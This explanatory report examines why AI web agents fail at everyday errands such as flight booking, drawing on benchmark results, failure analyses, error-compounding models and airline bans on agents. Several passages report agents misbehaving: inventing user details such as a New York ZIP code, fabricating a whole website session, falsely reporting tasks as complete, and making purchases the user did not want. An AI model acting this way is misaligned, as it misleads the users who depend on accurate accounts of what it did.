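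Current agents would probably do better on ClawBench than the models already tested on it. On EverydayBench, GPT-5.5 passed 17 tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 38, with the same harness and effort setting. GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5.4, which completed 6.5% of ClawBench tasks. But EverydayBench has no checkouts, so the improvement there can't be used to predict a ClawBench score.

Scores on office software are much higher. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents saw only screenshots, and several top models lost no points through wrong clicks or typing, so accurate clicking is evidently no longer a serious obstacle in these programs. Airline sites are harder because prices change during booking and the site may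 try to block automated visitors.

Agents still have difficulty with everyday tasks that involve messier material. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) presents a test of 100 tasks based on patterns in how people use AI agents. The test comes from the OpenClaw Foundation, whose harness Zhang and colleagues used for ClawBench. The tasks include booking venues and sorting out expenses, and the agents work from emails, calendar exports, receipts and PDFs (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*). The best result is 62.5%, by GPT-6 Astra (Faisal, 2026, *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks*). ShellBench tests how well agents handle a user's affairs, but not whether they can get through a live checkout.

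### Why the scores do not fit on one scale

Opus 5.5 scored 98% on the office tasks, 62.3% on WebArena-Pro and 54.55% on EverydayBench. Nobody has run one agent on all of these tests with the same harness and settings, so there is no way to convert a score on one into a score on another.

The definitions of success differ too much for the scores to be compared directly. Suppose an agent reaches the payment page with the right flight but without the checked bag the user requested. Bain would count this as a success. The ClawBench judge should fail it, because the order differs from the request. On WebArena-Pro, the run would fail if the bag were among the written criteria. On EverydayBench, where the agent would write a travel plan instead, a plan without the bag might still pass if the rest were good enough.

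The small number of travel tasks adds a further uncertainty. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 15 of 26 on WebArena-Pro, but another 26 tasks of the same kind would probably have given a somewhat different score. A 95% confidence interval shows how large this uncertainty is. One common method for small samples, the Wilson interval, uses the observed success rate p, the number of tasks n and the constant z = 1.96:

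(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

GPT-6.1 Sol completed 15 of the 26 travel tasks, which gives a confidence interval of 39% to 74%. Its true success rate on travel tasks of this kind could therefore be below half or close to three-quarters. Opus 5.5 completed 13, and a difference of two tasks is too small to show that GPT-6.1 Sol is better at travel. The best travel score on ClawBench, 4 out of 13, has an even wider interval, from 13% to 58%.

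These intervals account only for random variation in which tasks the researchers chose and how single runs went, not for judging errors, a different harness or later changes to an airline's website.

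## Where runs fail and how small errors add up

To find out why runs fail on ClawBench, Zhang and colleagues read the records of 38 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model with the highest score. Twelve runs had passed and 26 had failed. Some of the failed runs went wrong in more than one way, so there are 29 failure labels in total.

| What went wrong | Labels | Equivalent in the Los Angeles booking |
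|---|---|---|
| A bot check stopped the agent | 8 | The airline's site refuses to show any flights |
| The run ended before the final step | 7 | The agent never presses the payment button |
| The agent got stuck at login or sign-up | 5 | The agent signs in to the airline's site and goes no further |
| Wrong version of a product | 4 | A fare without the checked bag |
| Endless loop | 3 | The agent keeps reopening the calendar until time runs out |
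| Invented details | 2 | A phone number that isn't the passenger's |

The sample covers about a quarter of Sonnet 4.6's 102 failures, so it is better evidence that these kinds of failure happen than of how common each one is. The labelling is also a little inconsistent, because the researchers' example of an invented detail comes from the Make-A-Wish run, which the judge had passed.

Bot checks and some login problems come from the website. The other 16 labels describe runs that went wrong on pages the agent could use.

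### Misplaced clicks and difficult calendars

An agent can choose the right button and still miss it. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent whose every click landed at three-quarters of the intended distance from the left and top edges of the page. The harness sent screenshots 1,920 pixels wide, but the service running the model shrank them to about 1,440 pixels before the model processed them. The harness then applied the model's coordinates to the full-size page. If March 12 on a calendar was 1,200 pixels from the left edge, a click meant for it would land at 900, perhaps on another date.

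After Han corrected the conversion, the agent's clicks landed within 5 pixels of three targets that it had previously missed by 122 to 189 pixels. On 24 tasks that only involved looking up information, the corrected version succeeded 20 times, compared with 8 before. Both versions used Claude Opus 4.6. The new version included other changes, but Han credits most of the gain to the more accurate clicks, because misplaced clicks had kept the agent trying until it ran out of steps.

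*CI4A* (2026), a paper on making page controls easier for agents to operate, reports a similar fault with a calendar. Small differences in a computer's display settings shifted the coordinates, and in one test run none of the clicks on dates had any effect.

Agents have trouble with calendars even when the coordinates are right. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 97 kinds of page control, such as menus, sliders and date pickers, with 2,910 short tasks that took a person about five seconds on average. Agents completed 71.2% of the date and time tasks on average, and 59.4% when they worked from screenshots alone. The models tested are now old, and current ones may do better.

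A common mistake across all the controls was making the right selection but not confirming it, for example by not pressing "Apply". This accounted for 11.6% of failures in one classification and 20.0% in another, which covered a single model. In the flight booking, the agent might select March 12 but leave the calendar without pressing "Done", so the site searches for the date that was set before.

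*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure how much difficulty a calendar adds. The same task can appear on its imitation rail-ticket site with either a pop-up calendar or a plain box for typing the date. The published results don't yet separate the two versions.

### Wrong versions and invented details

ClawBench's own example of a wrong product is the McNuggets order from DoorDash, where the judge was probably mistaken about the item.

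*Where Did It Go Wrong?* provides better evidence, using imitation websites that contain look-alike items with the same title, price and category as the right one. The look-alikes differ from it only in details on the item's own page, such as the seller or the delivery policy. When the number of look-alikes rose from one to three, agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 kept about 90% of their success rate at finding the right item. The other four agents lost between 26% and 49% of theirs. The most common first mistake was opening the wrong item's page. Two fares on the same flight can also be look-alikes, if both cost $235 and only the fare conditions show which one includes a bag.

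An agent can fail a task by making one wrong choice in an otherwise correct purchase. In a rail task by Emelyanov and colleagues, the agent has to buy a ticket from Moscow to St Petersburg, and the software checks seven conditions, including both cities, the train, the tariff and the payment. An agent that picks the wrong tariff but meets the other six conditions scores zero.

Invented details are harder to catch because they often help a run to finish. In one ClawBench task, Qwen 3.5 had to get car insurance quotes for a user in Toronto from Insurify, a US site. The site rejected the Canadian postal code, so the agent entered 10001, a New York ZIP code, and reached the quotes. Zhang and colleagues present this run as a success, and it was skilful in most respects, but New York quotes are of little use to a driver in Toronto. An agent might similarly make up a US phone number if an airline's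 passenger form rejected the user's real one.

ClawBench's instructions are partly to blame. Agents must stop if required information is missing, but they may use "a reasonable default" for optional fields.

In one of Han's runs, the model made up an entire session with the website in a single reply, including the site's responses, and submitted an answer without having seen the data. An agent could likewise quote a fare without opening the airline's page. Han's harness now discards everything after the first action in each reply.

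### Loops

In one Airbnb task, Sonnet 4.6 carried out 1,204 browser actions before it reached the 30-minute limit. Gemini 3 Flash also got stuck in a loop, after it sent the harness a badly formed command while creating a poll on the scheduling site Doodle. The harness returned an error, and the agent sent nearly the same command again, adding the word "Inner" to the button's reference number. It received the same error in 125 of its 163 turns. Qwen 3.5 completed this task in 40 turns. It started moving through the calendar week by week, judged that this would take too long, and switched to the month view.

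Agents often do more in failed runs than in successful ones. Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 120 browser calls (instructions to the browser, such as a click or a request to read the page) in failed runs and 64 in successful ones. For Gemini 3 Flash, the medians were 74 and 45. These figures leave out runs that never got started. When Zhang and colleagues timed all of Sonnet 4.6's runs, failed runs were shorter, with a median of 540 seconds compared with 698 for successful ones. Some failed runs therefore go on for a long time, while others end early. Extra time would do little to help an agent that is repeating one mistake.

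Guan and colleagues found that 55.8% of failed runs ended in repeated actions. The share was fairly similar whatever the original problem was, so they treat loops as a symptom. One of Han's cases fits this view. An agent clicked the same drop-down list nine times and gave up because the open list, which the browser drew outside the page, never appeared in the screenshots. The same problem could occur with a list of nationalities on a passenger form, and better reasoning about flights would not fix it.

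### Stopping early and false reports of completion

For six of the eight models, Zhang and colleagues found many failures in which the agent reached the final confirmation step but didn't send the final request. They describe this as hesitation, but their most detailed example, the Soko Glam order, may have another explanation.

That record ended after 173 seconds, while the agent was still typing the address. The test itself may have cut the agent off, because ClawBench can end a run when its software intercepts the final request, and the checkout page had already sent a request that matched.

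*Where Did It Go Wrong?* compares successful and failed runs from the point where they diverge. It finds that some agents kept searching and opening pages after a successful run would have finished, while others acted before they had looked at enough pages. An agent that searches too long may still be comparing flights when the chosen fare sells out, and one that acts too soon may buy a fare without reading its baggage rules.

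Agents also report success too soon, as in the DoorDash run, where the order could not have gone through. The agent had never selected the fastest delivery, which the user had asked for. A traveller who trusted such a report might discover only at the airport that they have no ticket.

How often agents report finishing tasks they haven't completed depends heavily on the harness. Emelyanov and colleagues compared agents' reports with the websites' logs on 152 tasks. With the OpenManus harness, GPT-5.6 Luna reported finishing every task but had completed only 59%. With OpenHands, the same model reported finishing 63.8% and had completed 62.5%.

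Agents also make the opposite error of completing a task without reporting that they finished. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this in 18 of the 87 tasks it completed in OpenHands. A traveller who hears nothing after a successful booking might buy a second ticket.

### The arithmetic of forty steps

Suppose that each of the eight stages of the flight booking takes five actions, or 40 steps in all. The agent must get the first step right, then the second, and so on. The chance of getting them all right is the product of the chances at each step, given that everything before it went well:

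P(whole booking) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If every step succeeds independently with the same probability p, this becomes:

P(whole booking) = pⁿ

| Success per step | Average errors per 40 steps | Whole booking succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 4.4 | 1% |
| 95% | 2.0 | 13% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 99.9% | 0.04 | 96% |

An agent that gets 89% of its steps right would look competent for most of the booking but would complete only about one booking in a hundred. An agent can therefore score near zero while performing fairly well on each step.

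Modest improvements at each step can also raise the overall success rate quickly. If the error rate per step falls by half, from 11% to 5.5%, the success rate rises from 1% to 10%. Halving the error rate again raises the success rate to 33%, and a third halving raises it to 57%. On a test that gives no credit for partly finished bookings, steady progress of this kind would look like a long period of failure followed by a sudden improvement.

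The last few percentage points are harder to gain. An agent can make at most about one error in 380 steps to complete 90% of bookings, and about one in 4,000 to complete 99%.

Working backward from an agent's overall success rate isn't enough to tell whether it has many small weaknesses or a few large ones. Sonnet 4.6 passed a third of ClawBench's tasks, and its successful runs took a median of 64 browser calls. If a task takes 64 steps, a 98.3% chance of success at each step would produce that score. Guan and colleagues give an example with only five critical steps, each with an 80% chance of success, and the overall success rate is again about a third.

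### Unequal steps and shared causes

The steps in a real task differ greatly in difficulty. In *ComponentBench*, agents completed 91.6% of tasks with menus and other navigation controls but only 47.7% of drag-and-drop tasks. They completed 39.9% of tasks with sliders that set a range, although a person needs at most two actions to do these. Some flight-search sites use such sliders to limit departure and arrival times.

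If an agent had to use such a slider and got the other 39 steps right, it would complete only about 40% of bookings. Only the slider would need fixing, and that could more than double the success rate. An agent that nearly always fails at one step and gets the other 39 right could score 1%, the same as an agent whose errors are spread across all 40.

The assumption of independence does not hold either. Han's misplaced clicks came from a single fault that affected every click, and correcting it helped the whole run. Another fault spread from step to step. The model sometimes added stray formatting markers to its replies, and the harness typed them into search boxes. Because the harness also showed the model its earlier replies, the markers kept recurring. This affected 15 of 305 runs, and 12 of the 13 that Han could score failed.

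A mistake can also make the next one more likely. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from a company that trains computer-use agents, points out that an agent working alone may reach situations that were not in its training examples. An agent trained on smooth bookings may be unable to continue after a time-out returns it to a half-filled search form.

Errors that cluster in a few runs lower the overall success rate less than the same number spread evenly. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 bookings of 40 steps each and makes errors on 5% of the steps, or 2,000 errors. If the errors are independent, about 130 bookings succeed. If the errors fall on every step of 50 runs, the other 950 succeed. The formula pⁿ can therefore greatly underestimate the success rate when p is based on an average error rate.

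Repeated attempts at the same task suggest that agents' failures cluster. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, has published large sets of repeated runs, mostly on software tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites figures showing that in 83% of these sets, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. That share would have been about 60% if the outcomes were independent. If errands follow the same pattern, an agent that completes 13% of bookings across many airlines may succeed almost every time on a few sites and almost never on the rest.

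### Repairing mistakes

The simple formula treats every error as final, but an agent can often go back and correct one. If it makes an error with probability q at each step and repairs a share r of its errors, the chance of getting safely past a step becomes:

p = 1 − q(1 − r)

An agent that errs on 5% of its steps and never repairs an error completes 13% of 40-step bookings. If it repairs four errors in five, only 1% of its steps cause lasting damage and it completes 67%. Recovering from errors can therefore matter as much as avoiding them. The 67% estimate is somewhat optimistic, because repairs take extra steps and can introduce new errors.

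Agents do make such repairs. In the Insurify run, the site split the date of birth into three boxes, and Qwen 3.5's first method of filling them in had no effect. It switched to simulated typing, which worked, and finished the form after 94 turns. Agents seem to have become better at this over time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) compared samples of failed runs and found later models much better at adapting after a mistake than GPT-4, which tended to repeat the failed action.

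An agent first needs some sign that it has made a mistake. Han's harness originally reported "no detectable change" after some clicks that had worked, so the model abandoned the right approach. Han had to correct these reports, but found that accurate feedback alone didn't change the model's behaviour. The harness also needed fixed limits on some actions.

Some errors in a flight booking are easier to fix than others. If the agent leaves out a surname, the site shows an error message and the agent can fill it in. But the site will accept a flight from the wrong airport, a fare without the requested bag, or the wrong Friday. To fix these errors, the agent has to compare the order with the original request before it pays.

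### The half-life proposal

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's results on software and research tasks. He measured a task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it. In his model, the agent has a constant risk of failing, or "hazard", in each minute of that time. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a sample, with a half-life h:

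P(success on a task of length t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, its success rate is pⁿ, where p is the chance of getting through one minute without failing and n is the number of minutes rather than steps. Doubling a task's length then squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks.

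The model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which needs one more adjustable number. It predicts that the longest tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. He left open whether the model applied to other kinds of task, and METR's tasks did not include errands such as booking a flight.

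Ord withdrew the proposal in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

P(success on a task of length t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

λ sets the overall time scale, and k determines how the risk changes during the task. If k is 1, the risk is constant and the curve is Ord's original. If k is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

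With k at 0.6, an agent would complete 35% of tasks twice as long as its half-life, instead of the 25% implied by a constant risk, but it would do worse on short tasks. It would reach 99% success only on tasks less than one-thousandth as long as its half-life, compared with about one-seventieth under a constant risk. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% limit 20 times longer, so Ord calls such estimates "deeply uncertain". Using this kind of data to predict when agents will book flights with 99% reliability calls for the same caution.

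Zhao argues that the falling curve doesn't show a falling risk, because it mixes tasks of different difficulty. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

Suppose half of airline sites are easy and half are hard, and an agent succeeds at 99% of steps on the easy sites and 90% on the hard ones. It would complete 47% of 20-step bookings overall. Extrapolating from that figure with a constant risk of failure per step gives 22% for 40-step bookings, but the agent would complete 34%. The risk seems to fall during the booking, although it is constant on each site, because by the later steps most runs on the hard sites have already failed and the remaining runs are mainly on easy sites.

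Repeated runs of the same task can help to separate these explanations. Zhao analysed METR's repeated runs and found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. The results pointed to a risk that rises on average for all five leading models in the older of two data releases, and for three of the five leading models that Zhao could compare in the newer one. But this reading assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short task.

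Zhao tested that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic and found that it did not hold. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the task ended there, but in only 72% when the task continued to 48 steps. A second model showed a larger drop on longer chains. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which made even the early steps harder.

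Neither model was operating a browser, so the size of the effect may be quite different for browser agents. If agents behave similarly, adding a bag, a price cap and an arrival time to a request could make them more likely to get even the date wrong. Multiplying the success rates for separate calendars, menus and forms would then overestimate how often an agent completes the whole booking. Guan and colleagues measured success on individual controls and left it to future work to test how well those rates predict success on complete tasks.

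## When the website stops the agent

Airline websites block some agents before they can choose a fare. Bot checks and logins account for 13 of the 29 failure labels in the ClawBench runs that Zhang and colleagues examined. A better model may not reduce these failures, because site owners often put the obstacles there on purpose.

| Obstacle | What it protects | Where it appears in the Los Angeles booking |
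|---|---|---|
| Bot check | The airline's servers and seats, against software that searches or reserves in bulk | Usually at the search stage, before any flights appear |
| Login | The customer's account, stored cards and miles | Before the search or at passenger details, if the user books through an account |
| One-time code | The account, in case someone else has the password | Straight after the login |
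| Card verification | The cardholder and the bank, against payment with a stolen card | Payment |
| Terms of use | The airline's control over who may use its site and sell its tickets | Every stage, though the agent may never open the page that contains them |

A bot check on the search page ends the run before the agent has chosen anything, so the run provides no information about the other seven stages. Card verification can stop a run when nearly all the work is done. A test that gives no partial credit scores both runs as the same failure.

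One-time codes and card verification are meant to confirm that a particular person is taking part. An agent that reaches one of these checks should hand control to the user, as it should before paying. The booking can still succeed if the user is nearby with a phone, but the user can't leave the agent to finish the task alone.

Logins are a growing concern for banks and airlines, which struggle to tell customers from their AI assistants. Smalley (2026) reports in *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats* that these companies fear leaks when customers give agents their passwords. In early November 2026, Bank of America warned its customers never to share their passwords with agents.

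### United's ban

On November 11, 2026, United Airlines added AI agents to the prohibited practices in its contract of carriage, the agreement that passengers accept when they buy a ticket. Under the new wording, passengers may not use AI agents "to make, modify or service a Ticket" or to buy any other product or service (quoted in Schlappig, 2026, *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*).

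United's definition of an AI agent includes AI assistants, AI-enabled browsers and any other software that acts at least partly on its own to search for, book or manage United's products for a passenger. It applies "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions", so an agent that filled in the order for Los Angeles, waited for the user's approval and then paid would still break the contract.

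It is less clear whether the terms restrict an agent that only searches. Such an agent fits the definition, but the quoted clause doesn't list searching among the prohibited acts. Schlappig warns that the wording could still affect tools that look for seats available for miles. *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* (Southern, 2026) reports that United's updated terms also require written permission for AI agents and forbid AI systems from grounding their answers in its data, while search engines may still index its public pages. An agent may therefore need United's consent even to search for flights.

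United Airlines' *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) announces restrictions on agents that use the airline's own platforms and on those that go through travel agencies or aggregators, which are sites that gather fares from many sellers. The announcement refers to "unauthorized" agents, so United could still approve some. It doesn't explain how the airline will recognise an agent, so the ban alone isn't evidence that an agent would fail to get through United's site.

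United's main stated reason is security. A shared login can expose personal data, and an agent might buy something, change an account or spend miles against the customer's wishes. In Visa's shopping test, agents bought something in more than half of the attempts they failed, so the worry about unintended purchases is reasonable. United also says that agents could break federal rules. Its example is the declaration that bags contain no explosives, which is weaker support for a ban on booking because passengers make it at check-in.

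The airline may also have commercial reasons. Henry Harteveldt, an aviation analyst at Atmosphere Research Group, thinks United doesn't want another powerful intermediary alongside Google, price-comparison sites and online travel agencies (Slashdot, *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers*, 2026). Flight searches also cost airlines money, and AI agents could make a great many of them.

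Other airlines' terms can have similar effects. American Airlines requires service providers to get written permission before using its platforms. It may also deny a customer access if a booking someone else makes for them violates its terms.

### Law and infrastructure

Ten months before United's ban, Alex Imas and Andrey Fradkin argued that law and infrastructure hold agents back more than lack of skill does. According to PPC Land's account of their legal argument, a customer with an account is allowed to use a website, but it's unclear whether an agent acting for that customer has the same right. Many sites prohibit "robots" in their terms, and a company can argue that the word covers a customer's agent.

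A company that objects to an agent can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a federal appeals court held that continuing to access a site after an explicit prohibition counts as unauthorised access. A ban like United's might qualify as such a prohibition, although it is part of a contract with passengers rather than a direct order to an agent's developer.

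Imas and Fradkin expect many platforms to use this power because they earn money from advertising to people, while an agent can compare thousands of options and ignore the sponsored ones. A platform may therefore offer its own agent and block those that customers bring. They call the platform's version a "bowling-shoe agent", after the shoes that bowling alleys rent to customers. An airline's own agent might book the Los Angeles flight correctly, but the airline would have little reason to let it suggest a cheaper competitor.

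They propose a legal right to use an agent on any site the user is allowed to visit without one. The agent would have to use the user's credentials, act only on the user's instructions, identify itself as an AI, and collect no more data than the transaction needs. They accept that criminals can trick agents, for example by hiding instructions in a web page, but favor security standards over bans.

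The courts have since given agents' developers some encouragement. In August 2026, an appeals court set aside a temporary court order one retailer had won against a shopping agent that worked inside customers' accounts. The dispute centred on the developer's choice not to have the agent identify itself. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026), which reports the ruling, still describes the legal position as unsettled.

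The infrastructure part of the argument is harder to separate from skill. Imas and Fradkin give the example of the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, which became confused while trying to book a flight. They attribute its trouble to pages made for human eyes and hands. But people manage to choose seats on those pages, so the agent could equally be said to lack a skill that people have.

### Failures where nothing blocks the agent

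Sandbox tests measure how well agents perform when no company can block them. Even then, the best agents on WebArena-Pro failed more than a third of the tasks.

*Back to Basics* tested ten small, openly available agents on 369 everyday tasks across 65 websites that its researchers built and hosted. The best agent completed 54.7% of the tasks. The agents were weakest at dragging, with a success rate of only 12.4% on tasks such as setting a slider or drawing a signature. In 72% of the failed attempts at these tasks, the agent found the right slider or drawing area but went wrong during the drag or immediately afterwards, a problem that no change in the law would have fixed.

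The researchers left out the leading commercial models because of the cost, so these scores are weak evidence of how often a current product would fail. They do show that, at least for small models, many failures would remain even if websites removed every bot check.

The best support for the infrastructure argument comes from an experiment on a single imitation shop. *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (Elnaffar and Rashidi, 2026) compared two versions of the shop with the same products, prices, stock and checkout. In the ordinary version, the product data sat inside the page's program code. The "agent-ready" version also supplied the data in separate files, labelled more of its buttons and fields, and added details such as how recent the information was. Three models attempted five tasks ten times on each version, and two people marked the results.

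The agents fully succeeded in 74 of 150 runs on the ordinary site and 134 of 150 on the agent-ready one, where they needed an average of 6.5 steps instead of 9.3. Most of the improvement came from two tasks, extracting product details and comparing products, where success rates rose from about 20% to well over 90%. On the task that required a product to meet several conditions at once, the rate rose only from 60% to 77%, which could be due to chance. Of the five tasks, that one is the most similar to finding a nonstop flight that arrives before 6 p.m. and costs no more than $400 with a bag.

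The models in this experiment, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, are old, and one small shop can't represent the web. Newer models may gain less from a better site because they cope better with an ordinary one. Still, the better site raised the same agents' success rate from about half to nearly nine in ten. Imas and Fradkin are right that pages made for people cause many failures. Their claim that the agents' skill matters less is harder to accept, because agents still fail when they have full access, and current agents have not been tested in a comparable way on an airline's site.

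### Testing the website instead of the agent

Most benchmarks compare agents on the same websites. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues instead compare merchants, keeping the task and the method of visiting the same. They check whether an agent can reach an offer, whether the site's published terms are enough to decide on a purchase, and what evidence would later show what the agent agreed to.

The researchers visit each site in up to three ways. The first uses a simple program and the second uses an automated browser, both of which identify themselves and their operator. If a site refuses either one, the researchers record the refusal and go no further. The third uses a person's own browser, which an AI assistant operates while the person approves each step.

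The researchers checked access to 555 websites of merchants that two payment processors name as clients. Neither self-declared visitor could read even the home page at 105 of them (18.9%). The share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retail sites and 43% for travel sites. Only 35 of the sites were travel sites, so the 95% confidence interval for the travel share runs from about 28% to 59%. The processors' clients also may not be typical of travel companies.

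The researchers also fully assessed four large merchants. Three of them, an airline, a resort and a hotel, refused self-declared agents at the pages with their offers, but an agent using the person's own browser could read all three sites. A claim that "airlines block agents" therefore needs to specify the kind of agent. An agent that can read a page may still lack permission to book, as United's rule on supervised agents shows.

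An agent with access to the airline's site could check the total price against a budget, because the fares included taxes and carrier charges. The refund terms were less clear. According to one page, customers could cancel without penalty within 24 hours, but according to another, part of the fare was not refundable. An agent told to buy only a refundable ticket could read both pages correctly and still not know whether the ticket qualified.

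In a wider assessment of 330 online merchants, self-declared visitors could determine the full price at only 18. They never opened a cart or checkout, where many sites show the final total, so the result understates what an agent would see in the middle of a booking.

Each of the four full assessments is based on one visit from a network in Ontario and on the judgement of the same AI assistant, directed by an author. The researchers all work for Evolutionairy AI, a Toronto company, and they present the pilot as proof that such measurements are possible, not as a ranking of merchants.

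Their way of scoring incomplete evidence is useful beyond this benchmark. Let C be the share of the planned checks that gave a result, weighted by importance, and L the share that the site passed. The benchmark reports the score together with the lowest and highest values it could have had if the missing checks had all failed or all passed:

observed score = 100 × L/C

lowest = 100 × L

highest = 100 × (L + 1 − C)

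Two of the assessments, one of a hotel and one of a subscription service, received the same observed score of 50. A bot check hid most of the evidence for the hotel, so C was only 15% and the true score could have been anywhere from 7.5 to 92.5. For the subscription service, C was 90% and the true score could have been anywhere from 45 to 55.

### Which tasks to count

Websites also block agents during tests. *Back to Basics* reports that its main agent, a small model with a separate planning step, completed 65.5% of 536 WebVoyager tasks. The researchers had already removed 107 other tasks that were impossible or blocked.

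The agent completed about 351 tasks. Counting all 107 removed tasks as failures would lower its score to 54.6%, and counting them all as successes would raise it to 71.2%. The higher figure is unrealistic because nobody can complete an impossible task. The choice of denominator could lower the agent's score by up to 11 percentage points. On Online-Mind2Web, where the researchers removed only 20 of 300 tasks, counting the removed tasks as failures lowers the score from 33.9% to 31.6%.

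The case for scoring the full set of tasks is that it measures how useful the agent is today. If an airline's site blocks the agent, the traveller still has no ticket, even if the agent could otherwise have booked one. Keeping every task also prevents researchers from excusing failures selectively, since it isn't always obvious whether a site blocked the agent or the agent failed on its own.

The argument for using the smaller set is that it measures agents' skill, so it can show whether newer models are improving. Scores on the full set also depend on airlines' policies. If several airlines adopted and enforced United's policy, every agent's score on the full set could fall even though no agent had become worse at using websites.

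Both sides can agree to drop a task that requires a hotel room in March 2024, because that date has passed and the task measures neither skill nor usefulness. They disagree only about tasks that a person could complete but a site won't let an agent attempt. These tasks are unlikely to be a random sample. If travel sites block agents more often than other sites do, as the merchant survey suggests, removing blocked tasks leaves a test with a smaller share of travel tasks. A good score on that test would be weaker evidence that agents can book flights than a good score on the original.

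Blocking also depends on the agent and the network. If researchers remove the tasks on which their own agent was blocked, then compare its score with another agent's score on the full set, their agent gains an unfair advantage. Every agent needs the same list of tasks, drawn up without looking at which agents passed. Akkil and colleagues instead let a person solve bot checks during the run, so their results are for an agent with human help.

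The simplest solution is to publish blocked runs as a separate count. Suppose an agent attempts 100 bookings, completes 40, fails 30 and is blocked on the other 30. Its success rate is 40% across all attempts, which is the relevant figure for a traveller choosing a product today, and 57% across the attempts that weren't blocked. A reader with all three counts can calculate either figure.

### Booking through an interface for agents

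Several travel companies have also built apps that work inside chatbots, which let agents search without using the website. The chatbot sends the app the cities, dates and number of passengers, and the app returns a list of flights or hotels as data. This gives the agent something like the direct database access that early dialogue systems had, so it no longer has to click on a tiny calendar cell or pass a bot check.

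Such an app is useful only if the user connects it and the chatbot then chooses to use it. In July 2026, Skift's *The Hidden Hurdle in AI Travel Planning* reported on tests of travel apps in ChatGPT and Claude that could return prices and booking buttons. Even after Skift had connected Booking.com, Expedia and Viator, ChatGPT initially said it could not use them. Each app worked only after further prompting. Claude used its apps, called "connectors", with little difficulty. Skift describes the results as a snapshot, and both products may have changed since.

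ChatGPT's failure here had nothing to do with operating a website, and success with an app would be equally weak evidence of web skill. An agent that books the Los Angeles flight through an app has understood the request, supplied the right date and passenger details, and perhaps remembered the bag and the price cap. It would need those abilities on an airline's website too, but it would also have to handle the site's calendar, seat map and unexpected pop-ups. Booking through an app doesn't test those skills, so the result shouldn't count towards a score for browser agents.

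A correct ticket is just as good for the traveller however the agent bought it. The main drawback of booking through an app is coverage, because an agent that sees only the airlines in that app can't establish that a flight is the cheapest nonstop. United's restrictions also apply to travel agencies, and it's unclear from its announcement whether an agency's app inside a chatbot counts as authorised.

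Technical standards for purchases by agents could let agents buy from more websites. One such standard, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, uses digital signatures to record what the user authorised and what was in the cart. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out that these signatures don't prove that the cart matched the user's request. A signed order for March 13 would still be wrong if the user had asked for March 12. The standards also work only with merchants that adopt them. In March 2026, the company behind one large assistant scaled back checkout inside its chat and sent buyers to the merchants' own checkouts.

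## Measuring progress in runs that do not finish

When a test is so hard that most agents score near zero, it cannot distinguish an agent that nearly works from one that is hopeless. Researchers call this a floor effect. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) gave an early example from live websites. Agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each completed four of 40 tasks. When the researchers forgave one mistake per task, the GPT-3.5 agent passed seven and the GPT-4 agent passed ten. The looser score showed a difference that the plain success rate did not, though a gap of three tasks could be due to chance.

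Evaluators usually give an unfinished run partial credit, a score for the parts of the task it completed. They calculate this score in several ways, which can produce very different results for the same failed booking.

### Stages and milestones

The simplest method measures how far a run got. *RangeFactory* (2026), a computer-security test in which agents pursue a series of goals in a fixed order, scores each run as follows and then averages over runs:

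progress = deepest verified stage / number of stages

An agent that completes six of the eight stages of the Los Angeles booking and then stops scores 75%. The method needs a fixed order of stages and a check for each one, but airline sites arrange their pages differently. An agent can also make a mistake on a page and still reach the next one, so a check that only confirms it got there can give credit for incorrect work.

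Agents can reach milestones in different orders. Pan and colleagues introduced milestones to tests on live websites as "key nodes", the steps that every successful run must include. One of their tasks is to find top-rated upcoming adventure films on Rotten Tomatoes. An agent can start from the homepage or a search engine, and can sort the films before or after filtering them. But it must open the page of upcoming films, filter by genre and sort the list, so the task has three milestones.

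completion rate = milestones reached / milestones in the task

The software recognises most milestones by the page's address, which is less likely to change in a redesign than a button's position. The best agent, based on GPT-4, had a completion rate of 48.8% but finished only 23.1% of the tasks.

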